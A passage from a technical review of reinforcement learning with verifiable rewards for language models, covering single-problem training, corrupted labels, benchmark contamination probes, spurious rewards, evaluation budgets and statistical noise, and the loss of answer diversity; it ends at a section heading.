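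How can one problem teach so much? Mostly it can't, and the improvement comes from abilities the model already had. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained an answer in the required box, and as many as 40% ended in endless repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the verifier could read, right or wrong, training on the sail problem still brought the score to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers brought it to 72.8%. About 29 of the 37 points are therefore available without any information about correctness. Simply showing the untrained model the sail problem with a solution it had written itself gave 59.0%. The results of Rahman and colleagues fit this explanation: Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.3 points on MATH-500 after training on eight *science* problems. (Qwen models may also have seen some test problems in pretraining, a possibility that the next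 section examines.)

The remaining seven points are harder to dismiss. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single selected mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem built to combine several disciplines worked even better.

Progress after saturation seems to depend on keeping the policy's answers varied. A group of eight correct rollouts produces no update. Wang and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which made the policy fail occasionally, so updates continued. Without the bonus, scores improved little after step 150. Rahman and colleagues used no entropy bonus and stopped at step 496, which may be why they saw so little improvement after saturation.

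Llama gained much less from training on one problem, going from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500. But it reached only 43.2% when trained on all 1,209 problems, which counts against the idea that small training sets limit Llama's gains.

### Memorized wrong answers

A model that fits wrong labels as readily as right ones is probably not learning to solve the problems. Rahman and colleagues tested this by corrupting some of the labels in their sets of 2,048 problems. For each problem they picked, they drew 96 answers from the model and replaced the correct label with the most common wrong answer. The label of the cube problem, for instance, would change from 72 to 84.

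With up to 30% of labels corrupted, test scores in most settings stayed close to those with clean labels. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama got worse in both subjects at 50% corruption and above, as did Qwen on the graph puzzles. Llama's training reward in mathematics followed almost the same curve regardless of how many labels were corrupted.

This resembles the mazes with random rewards in the previous section, where agents earned high rewards although there was nothing general to learn. The mazes are clearer evidence of memorization because their rewards were arbitrary, whereas each wrong label here was already the model's most common wrong answer. In the cube example, switching the label to 84 would raise the policy's reward from 0.25 to 0.75 before any training, and the policy would only have to answer 84 more often to reach 1.

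Wang and colleagues show how much it matters whether the model can guess the wrong label. They trained on the sail problem with four different stored answers:

| Stored answer | Did training accuracy saturate? | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (the original) | yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more precise) | yes | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | yes | 57.0% |
| 929,725 (wrong, and the model never gives it) | no | 64.4% |

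The absurd label, 929,725, did less damage than the plausible but wrong label, 4. No rollout ever matched 929,725, so every reward was zero and the model learned nothing from the rewards. Its improvement came from the entropy bonus, which gave 65.4% when the researchers removed the reward term. When the label was 4, rollouts could earn rewards, and the policy learned to produce that wrong answer. It still finished 21 points above the untrained model.

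Random label errors in a larger dataset do little harm for the same reason, but systematic errors that match the model's own mistakes are more dangerous. When Wang and colleagues shifted 60% of the labels in their 1,209 problems by random amounts, the average score on six tests fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% of the labels wrong, it fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% they got from training on the sail problem alone.

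### Does the reasoning support the answer?

If Llama memorizes answers, its accepted rollouts should contain reasoning that doesn't support their final answers. To check for this, Rahman and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, grade how well the reasoning in each rollout supported the final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A coherent derivation got 1, one with substantial gaps got ½, and an answer that contradicted the reasoning or looked like a lucky guess got 0. The researchers had 16 rollouts graded for each of 8 training prompts at selected checkpoints, and they call the share of rollouts graded 1 the model's faithfulness.

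In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct rollouts were faithful than of Qwen's. Llama's answers to the training problems were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety couldn't explain its poor generalization.

Faithfulness separated the models less clearly in the other two domains. In science, nearly all the models' correct answers were faithful, and on the graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar shares of faithful correct answers. The researchers then measured variety among the faithful answers only, and the best-generalizing model ranked first in all three domains. This measure is sensible, but they arrived at it after variety alone and faithfulness alone had each failed to separate the same few models, so it needs testing on others.

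It is also unclear how far to trust the judge, o3. Its agreement with two other models was decent, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the comparison used 16 outputs from a Qwen model, and the claim depends on o3 judging Llama's outputs correctly.

Rahman and colleagues tried to instil faithfulness before reinforcement learning to test whether it causes generalization. They started from the Llama-3.2-3B base model and trained one copy on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned both versions on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Finally, they ran RLVR in three difficult conditions: with 8 training problems, with 70% of labels corrupted, or with no labels, where the majority answer among 16 samples was treated as correct.

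Fine-tuning on reasoning traces made the answers more faithful, delayed saturation, and led to real test gains when the model trained on 8 problems or on majority answers. Fine-tuning on solutions alone barely helped, except for modest gains under corrupted labels in the copy of the model with extra pretraining. Combining extra pretraining with fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave the best results in every condition. The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or got worse.

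Training before RLVR has a large effect on whether RLVR generalizes, and the comparison between traces and solutions is good evidence that learning to reason step by step matters. But the comparison doesn't isolate faithfulness, because training on the traces also led the model to write much longer answers, and the traces contained almost four times as many training tokens as the solutions. Faithfulness, answer length, and the number of training tokens could each delay saturation. A better test would vary how well the traces support their answers while keeping the traces' length and number fixed.

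### More training reward for the same test score

Ye and colleagues pruned the weight changes during training and got a much lower training reward but almost the same test score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a task in which the model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. After each pruning, they scaled up the remaining change to match the size of the full change, then continued training.

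They infer that the discarded changes mostly helped the model fit the training puzzles. But standard training didn't do worse on the test, so those changes caused no measured harm on this task.

The extra reward may not reflect fitting to the training puzzles. If the run hadn't yet repeated its puzzles, the logged reward was itself a score on new ones, and the two curves differ for some other reason, possibly sampling. If training raises a policy's chance of answering a puzzle correctly from 60% to 95%, its average reward over sampled rollouts goes up by 35 points. But a test that always takes the model's most likely answer may show no change, because the right answer was already the most likely one. Ye and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe standard training as over-optimizing the model's sampling strategy.

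The experiment shows that training reward is a poor guide for choosing between two training methods. Showing overfitting would require scoring both models on the training puzzles and on new ones, with the same sampling settings.

### Runs with and without a visible gap

The Dafny project in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* comes closer to that comparison because it used the same reward on 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a validation reward of 0.022.

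| Step | Passes over the data | Training reward | Validation reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 (best validation score) | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.013 |
| 500 (end) | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 | 0.212 |

Training reward rises while the validation score turns down, which looks like textbook overfitting. The downturn is weak evidence, though. With one sample for each of 265 tasks, the validation score has a standard error of about 0.03, and step 430 had the best score of about a hundred evaluations, so some of its lead was probably luck. The wider gap between training and validation scores is stronger evidence, although each training score comes from a batch of only 16 prompts. Some specifications were also loose enough for a trivial program to satisfy them, which inflates both scores.

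The project then filtered out the weak specifications and trained again on 919 tasks. Validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. This time training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so tracking only the train-test gap would have missed that the model lost most of its gains on new tasks.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, report a much longer divergence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems, and training reward kept rising for more than 700 steps, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME stalled at around step 140 and later fell. They call this "RL overfitting". However, the AIME problems differ from the training data, and without held-out problems from the training source, it is impossible to tell how much of the divergence is a train-test gap and how much is limited transfer to harder problems.

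Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints and counted the test problems that the earlier one solved and the later one didn't. The share was often above 10% and reached 35% for checkpoints far apart in training. Newly solved problems made up for these losses early in training, but less and less as training continued.

Some of that turnover must be noise. Zeng and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem. If one correct answer counts as a solution, a problem with a 3% success rate on each attempt has a 62% chance of being solved. Even if two checkpoints were identical, the earlier one would solve it and the later one wouldn't in 23% of cases. Still, the losses grew with the distance between checkpoints, which sampling noise alone wouldn't produce. Zeng and colleagues also recovered some of the losses by collecting correct answers from checkpoints throughout a run, fine-tuning the starting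 model on them, and repeating the cycle. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 34.4%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which training and test performance stayed close throughout. It trained Llama models to produce output that follows a formal grammar, for tasks such as classifying abstracts and finding names in text. Memorization is unlikely with this method because it trains only a small add-on to the network, applies a KL penalty, and has no stored answers. The reward comes from a frozen copy of the model and is based on how probable the output is given the input and how probable the input is given the output.

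A small gap between training and test performance did not guarantee success. When Tuccio and colleagues used only one of the two ratings as the reward, training and test performance also stayed close, but the smallest model's classification score fell from 0.384 to 0.288 with the first rating and to 0.309 with the second. Either rating alone was a misleading reward, equally so for training inputs and new ones.

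### How many times can a prompt be reused?

The most direct experiment is in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025). They held the total amount of training fixed and varied how many times each problem was repeated. With a reuse factor of 25, for example, a run went 25 times through a set one twenty-fifth the size. The smaller sets had the same mix of difficulty as the full set. The error rate on held-out mathematics problems didn't get significantly worse up to a factor of 25, but there were clear signs of overfitting at 100. Tan and colleagues conclude that the total number of updates matters more than the number of different problems, as long as the repetition stays moderate.

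A rough comparison of the runs in this section points the same way:

| Run | Training prompts | Step at which the test score peaked or levelled off | Times each prompt had come up by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, sail problem | 1 | 1,860 | 238,000 |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8 | about 300 | 2,400 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger set | 1,209 | about 1,000 | 106 |
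| Dafny, original tasks | 618 | 430 | 11 |
| Dafny, filtered tasks | 919 | 120 | 6 |

The number of repetitions varies by a factor of about 40,000 and the number of steps by a factor of about 15. Steps aren't equivalent across runs, because batch sizes and tasks differ, but a rule such as "stop after ten passes" clearly doesn't work in general. In the 20-pass MATH run described earlier, for example, the validation score had already levelled off by pass 5.

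The choice of prompts to repeat also matters. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses prompts the policy solves about half the time, since these are most likely to produce both successes and failures. Test accuracy at first rose faster than in ordinary training, but with heavy reuse it levelled off earlier, and ordinary training eventually caught up.

In *Learning from Less* (2026), training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty worked about as well as training on 500 easy ones. Adding more mixed problems made the results worse, probably because the larger runs stopped too soon. The amount of computation was fixed, and validation scores were still improving when training ended.

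The safe range of up to 25 repetitions comes from Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics, where Rahman and colleagues found that training on 8 problems worked nearly as well as training on 2,048. Shrinking the training set to a twenty-fifth of its size could reduce performance much more for a model that has more to learn from the problems themselves, as Llama seemed to in their experiments.

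## How much of a reported gain comes from leaked test questions, unequal budgets or chance?

A small train-test gap is evidence against overfitting only if the model has never seen the test problems. Developers pretrain models on web text that includes many popular benchmarks and their solutions. If test problems are in the training data (contamination), a policy can score as well on them as on its training prompts without having learned anything general, and RLVR can raise its score just by making it better at recalling them. Even on a clean test set, the measured gain will be too large if the researchers tested the base model under worse conditions, and if the test is small, the gain may be due to chance.

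### Half-shown test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination by giving models the first part of a test question and letting them continue with their most likely text. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

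The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing text exactly after seeing 60% of a question.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given only 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%.

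Qwen has no general talent for guessing how questions end. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the probe on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. With 80% of each question shown, Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of the questions exactly, a Llama 3 model 19.9% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 12.5%. Recall of MATH-500 also grew with model size, from 6.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 45.6% for one with 30 billion parameters.

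The exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between old and new tests. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Tu and colleagues got 41.2% exact completions and Wu and colleagues got 54.6%, though both showed the model the same share of each question. The probe also detects only near-verbatim memory, so a score of zero doesn't prove that no test questions leaked. It also doesn't measure how many of the recalled problems the model could have solved anyway.

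### Rewards that carry no information

The results in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) strongly suggest that gains on MATH-500 can mislead. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on the benchmark, with five different rewards.

| A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
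| it matches a wrong answer that the base model often gives | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it has any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, the random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points and the correct reward added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Spurious rewards mostly left the scores of Llama and OLMo 2 models about the same or lowered them.

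Random rewards make likely tokens even likelier, an effect that Shao and colleagues traced to the clip in GRPO. Without the clip, rewards decided by a coin toss would push each token's probability up as much as down on average, and the pushes would cancel. The clip blocks pushes that would move the probability further from its starting value once it has changed by more than a fraction ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, the clip blocks pushes up but not down, so the probability tends to fall back. Below 0.4, it blocks pushes down but not up, so the probability tends to rise. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever applies and the net push is upward.

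To test this, the researchers removed the clip, or made only one update per batch so that it never took effect. Random rewards then gave no robust improvement, although some runs improved because of the random seed.

Clipping can explain how rewards that carry no information change a model, but whether its scores rise depends on what its likely tokens lead to. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, the model's habit of writing Python in its answers even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers included Python. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code above 90%. Just making every answer start with a sentence about using Python raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

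Code reasoning can't fully explain the gains. When answers containing Python earned no reward, the gain from the box reward disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from training on incorrect labels remained.

Wu and colleagues argue that the likely tokens lead to memorized answers. They generated new arithmetic problems, each a chain of 5 or 10 operations, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model until it beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable gains that were marginal at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the MATH-500 results. But the new problems also differ from competition problems in other ways, such as being chains of arithmetic with long decimal answers, so this comparison can't isolate contamination.

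*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench after training with spurious rewards, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. That looks more like better formatting than recall. The paper also reports signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. However, it chose to study MATH-500 and Minerva Math because their scores shifted most. Qwen completed almost no Minerva questions in the partial-prompt probe, so verbatim recall of the questions is a poor explanation for the Minerva gains.

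Some of the gain comes from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template (the standard wrapper around a user's message) substantially lowers the scores of Qwen base models, and that much of the apparent improvement only recovers the score the model gets without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between official or standardized results and the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including work by Shao's team.

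The later re-run by Tu and colleagues gives an estimate of the size of this effect. In that re-run, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 67.7% on MATH problems. Against that baseline, random rewards would have raised the score by about 3 points instead of 21, and correct rewards by about 11 instead of 29. These estimates are rough because the prompts and sampling settings differed. The difference of nearly 8 points between correct and random rewards doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is better evidence of how much it helps for the rewards to be correct.

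Researchers still disagree about why spurious rewards can raise scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under spurious rewards makes a model's outputs more deterministic, but that lowering entropy isn't enough to improve performance. It also offers a model of how spurious rewards could help even without contamination. The researchers believe their training problems were new to Qwen, but the test problems could still have leaked. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, lists clipping, contamination and general model strength as competing explanations. It describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues put clipping first among the explanations and say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

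For anyone testing a new training method, running a control matters more than knowing what causes the gain. A gain of 20 points on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence for a method if random rewards produce as large a gain in the same set-up.

### Prompts seen during RLVR

Test problems can also leak into the RLVR prompts. Standard detectors look for text to which the model gives unusually high probability, but RLVR has no target text to memorize. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead measured how similar a model's answers to a prompt are, because they become more alike as the model trains on that prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for about six passes over a dataset and counted the three-word fragments of reasoning that recurred across answers. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for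 training prompts and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones.

Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, samples 32 answers to a prompt and computes the edit distance between every pair, meaning the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It then takes each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and averages the first $k$:

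$$\text{Min-}k\text{NN}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}d_{(t)}(x)$$

The researchers used $k=10$. A low score suggests that the model trained on the prompt. The method needs only the answers, not token probabilities or the base model. It took 6.65 seconds per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Across eight models, the detector's average AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the best alternative. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random seen prompt as more suspicious than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rewording the prompts barely changed the AUC (0.72 before, 0.71 after). In a model trained on several domains, detection worked better for mathematics (0.80) than for code (0.69).

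An AUC of 0.70 can help show that a whole benchmark leaked, but it is too low to establish that any single question did. If the scores of seen and unseen prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unseen prompts catches only about 30% of seen ones.

Problem difficulty may also confound the results for the four publicly released models, because the seen prompts came from the training sets and the unseen ones mostly from hard competitions, and answers to harder problems may vary more. The four controlled tests used the same kind of logic puzzle for both groups and averaged 0.68, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason the method works. But the results ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, and with only 100 prompts per test, 0.57 is hardly distinguishable from guessing. Since answers to unseen prompts converge too, anyone using the method needs a comparison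 set of similar problems that the model definitely hasn't seen.

### A model with a searchable training set

Detectors are unnecessary when the training data is public. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied OLMo 2, whose developers published its full training corpus. They tested models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K training set, which the corpus includes, and on problems it doesn't include. The unseen problems included the GSM8K test set and GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K-style problems. Subtracting the pass@1 of the supervised fine-tuned version from that of the RLVR version gives these gains, in points:

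| Model size | Seen: GSM8K training set | Unseen: GSM8K test set | Unseen: GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.7 | 56.5 | 50.0 |
| 13B | 15.0 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| 32B | 10.2 | 12.1 | 16.2 |

At 7 billion parameters, nearly all of the gain carried over to unseen problems. The larger models gained more on unseen problems than on seen ones, partly because they had less room to improve on the seen ones. The RLVR version scored 2 to 6 points higher on the GSM8K training set than on the test set, but the supervised version had a similar gap, so RLVR didn't cause it.

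This is good evidence that gains on grade-school mathematics can be real. It doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because OLMo 2's developers also tuned the models on preference data between the two stages. Exact string matching can also miss reworded copies of the "unseen" problems.

Exposure mattered more for facts. The largest model correctly answered 80–83% of multiple-choice questions about facts in its corpus, but 44% of those about later events. That gap is probably exaggerated, because Ye, Kim and colleagues removed every question about later events that any of the models could answer in open-ended form.

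### Unequal budgets

A sampling budget is the number of answers a model may give to each problem. Some papers report pass@k for the RLVR model but give the base model only one or a few attempts. A model with a 25% chance of solving each problem per attempt would score 65 percentage points higher on pass@8 than on pass@1.

Tu and colleagues re-tested published models with the same verifier, family of prompts and budget, averaging pass@1 over 32 answers per problem. Their main comparison sets each model's published score against its re-run score, which doesn't directly show how much RLVR helped. But they also re-tested the models from which the RLVR runs had started, so the gains can be worked out:

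| RLVR model | AIME 2024, published | AIME 2024, re-run | Starting model, re-run | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 | 31.2 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 | 31.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 | 31.2 | +7.4 | +6.5 |
| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | 48.1 | 45.6 | 31.2 | +14.5 | +9.8 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 | 53.2 | +13.2 | +12.6 |
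| AceReason-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 | 67.8 | +9.5 | +17.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | 15.6 | +35.9 | +27.8 |

Matching the conditions eliminates the gains of the first two models. The other five keep substantial gains, including on AIME 2025, where the partial-prompt probe found almost no sign of leaked questions in the Qwen models. These results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests.

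Published AIME 2024 scores were higher than the re-run scores for six of the seven models, by 5 points on average across all seven. Over all 14 comparisons, which include other benchmarks, the average difference was only 2 points, and the published score was lower in six cases. Developers could have produced this pattern by choosing checkpoints or settings by their AIME 2024 scores, but nobody has tested that explanation. Some published scores were already averages over 32 or 64 answers. Averaging doesn't inflate pass@1, so the differences for those scores must come from prompts, sampling settings, test versions or luck.

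Two models that give the same number of answers still have unequal budgets if one writes much longer answers. On AIME 2024, DAPO-Qwen-32B's median answer was 6,627 tokens, compared with 1,165 for its starting model. Its 36-point gain is a real improvement for users, but part of it comes from using more computation per answer. DeepScaleR improved while its answers got shorter, from 16,363 to 9,780 tokens, so longer answers can't explain its gain.

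Tu and colleagues propose that papers plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, using the same settings. They also ask for a contamination check and at least one test set that passes it.

### Guesses in place of abstentions

A verifier that gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" doesn't penalize guessing. Suppose a model attempts 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 right. After training, it attempts all 1,000, gets the same 100 right, and guesses correctly on 25 of the 500 it used to skip. Its overall accuracy rises from 10% to 12.5%, but it also gives wrong answers to the other 475.

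To separate the two effects, Tu and colleagues counted unanswered factual questions and measured accuracy only on questions that every model in the comparison had attempted.

| Models compared | Unanswered questions | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and RL-Reasoning-14B | 1,136 → 103 | 12.5% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and RL-Reasoning-32B | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% |
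| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% |

In the Qwen pairs, the models attempted far more questions but weren't any more accurate on the shared ones. DeepSeek-R1 did become more accurate. Supervised training on the outputs of a reasoning model cut abstentions just as sharply, to 102 and 76 unanswered questions at the two Qwen sizes, so the effect isn't specific to reinforcement learning. (A later section covers the related loss of calibration on unfamiliar questions.)

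For this reason, a factual benchmark should report abstentions alongside accuracy. The problem is smaller for competition mathematics, where guesses are seldom right and models rarely abstain, but an answer cut off by a length limit has the same effect on the score as an abstention. A model that learns to finish within the limit will score higher without learning to solve any new problems.

### The arithmetic of chance

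An AIME test has 30 problems. If a model gives one answer to each and gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{30}}\approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points. Sampling more answers per problem reduces this error, but only in part. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving problem $i$, with $n$ problems and $m$ answers to each. Then

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{choice of problems}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{m}}_{\text{sampling of answers}}\Big)$$

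The first term doesn't contain $m$. It reflects the fact that another 30 problems of the same kind might have been easier or harder for this model. Its size depends on how the model's 50% average comes about:

| Chance of solving each of the 30 problems | Standard error, 1 answer each | 32 answers each | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every problem | 9.1 points | 1.6 | 0 |
| spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
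| 100% for half of them, 0% for the rest | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Comparing two models on the same problems reduces noise, because a hard set lowers both scores. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the gain varies from problem to problem. If its standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error of the average gain on 30 problems is 5.5 points, even with unlimited answers per problem. Reducing that to 2.5 points takes 144 problems. AIME 2025 has only 30, so the gains of up to 4.5 points from spurious rewards could easily be noise. MATH-500 is more precise, with a standard error of about 2 points for one model at 72%, but leaked questions can still inflate its scores.

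Random seeds affect results during both evaluation and training. The evaluation seed determines which answers are sampled, and Tu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that seeds and decoding settings alone can shift AIME scores by 3 to 5 points. The training seed determines which rollouts the policy learns from, and researchers can't measure its effect by re-testing a single trained model. That effect can be large: in Shao's runs without clipping, scores rose with some seeds and fell with others. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds, but the average of three runs is still imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side, so a standard deviation of 2 points gives an interval of about 5 points each way.

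Decoding settings and answer extractors cause errors that don't average out. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, can rank two models differently from sampling. An extractor that looks only inside the required box marks a correct answer outside it as wrong, while one that accepts the right number anywhere would pass a solution to the cube problem that mentions the correct answer, 72, but ends in 84. When the same extractor supplies both the training reward and the test score, a model that learns to write for that extractor appears to have improved at mathematics. This effect can be large, as in Shao's experiments, where the box reward produced nearly half the gain of correct rewards without checking any answers. Scoring the same saved answers with a second extractor tests for this and takes little compute.

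Reporting the best of many checkpoints biases the score upward. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, each with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% over the same 30 problems. With one answer per problem, sampling alone gives each score a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the best checkpoint appears about 14 points better than it is. With 32 answers per problem, the bias shrinks to about 2.5 points, which is still as large as some published improvements. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another removes the bias.

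## Why does training reduce the variety of a model's answers, and does that matter?

A model's answers can become less varied even when its pass@1 really improves, as measured on a large, clean test. This loss of variety begins because the reward is the same for every correct answer.

### Every correct answer earns the same reward

There are at least two good ways to solve the cube problem from the first section. One starts with the 54 squares of the outer surface, subtracts 6 for the holes and adds 24 for the tunnel walls. The other adds up the exposed faces of the 20 small cubes that remain, with 3 on each of the 8 corner cubes and 4 on each of the 12 edge cubes. Both give 72, so the verifier returns 1 for both.

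For a prompt $x$ with a set of correct answers $\mathcal{Y}^+(x)$, RLVR without a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^+(x)}\pi(y\mid x)$$

averaged over prompts. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers maximises this objective. The proof is short: the sum equals 1 for any such policy and can't exceed 1. A policy that always counts small cubes is therefore exactly as good as one that mixes the two methods. (A KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the reference model's mix.)

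Since the objective doesn't determine the mix, sampling does. Suppose the policy solves the cube problem 25% of the time, 20% by subtraction and 5% by counting cubes. Eight rollouts then contain 1.6 subtraction solutions on average and 0.4 counting solutions. All correct rollouts get the same advantage, so subtraction gets four times the reinforcement. Lochab and colleagues show that one update changes the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers by, on average,

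$$\eta\,A^+K\,\big(\pi(y_1\mid x)-\pi(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A^+$ the advantage of a correct rollout and $K$ the number of rollouts. This is positive whenever $y_1$ is the more common answer, and it grows as the gap widens. The formula assumes that each answer has its own adjustable score. In a real network, reinforcing one method also affects others that share its steps, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its speed.

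In a toy experiment with three correct outputs, training put nearly all the probability on the one that was most likely at the start. When all outputs started out equally likely, chance in the early samples determined which one became dominant.

Lochab and colleagues call the loss of a method irreversible once its probability is far below $1/K$, because it then almost never appears in a group of $K$ rollouts. "Irreversible" is a bit strong, since training returns to the same prompts. A method with a steady probability of 1% has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 20 passes of eight rollouts each. At 0.01%, the chance is under 2%.

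The number of rollouts matters in a less obvious way. If $\mu$ is the policy's total chance of success and $\tau$ is the part that comes from a rare method, Plyusov and colleagues calculate the probability that a group of $N$ produces an update but contains no example of the rare method:

$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare method, so the risk is highest for groups of intermediate size. The second column below shows the formula's results for the cube example, with $\mu=0.25$ and $\tau=0.05$. The other two columns show the average mathematics scores that Plyusov and colleagues measured after training Qwen2.5-7B.

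| Rollouts per prompt | Update misses the rare method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 56% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 43% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

The close match is partly luck, since other values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ would move the peak. Still, eight rollouts is a common choice, and it gave the worst pass@256 here. With two rollouts, the trained model beat the untrained one on both measures, so RLVR doesn't have to reduce pass@256.

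### How entropy falls, and why training then stalls

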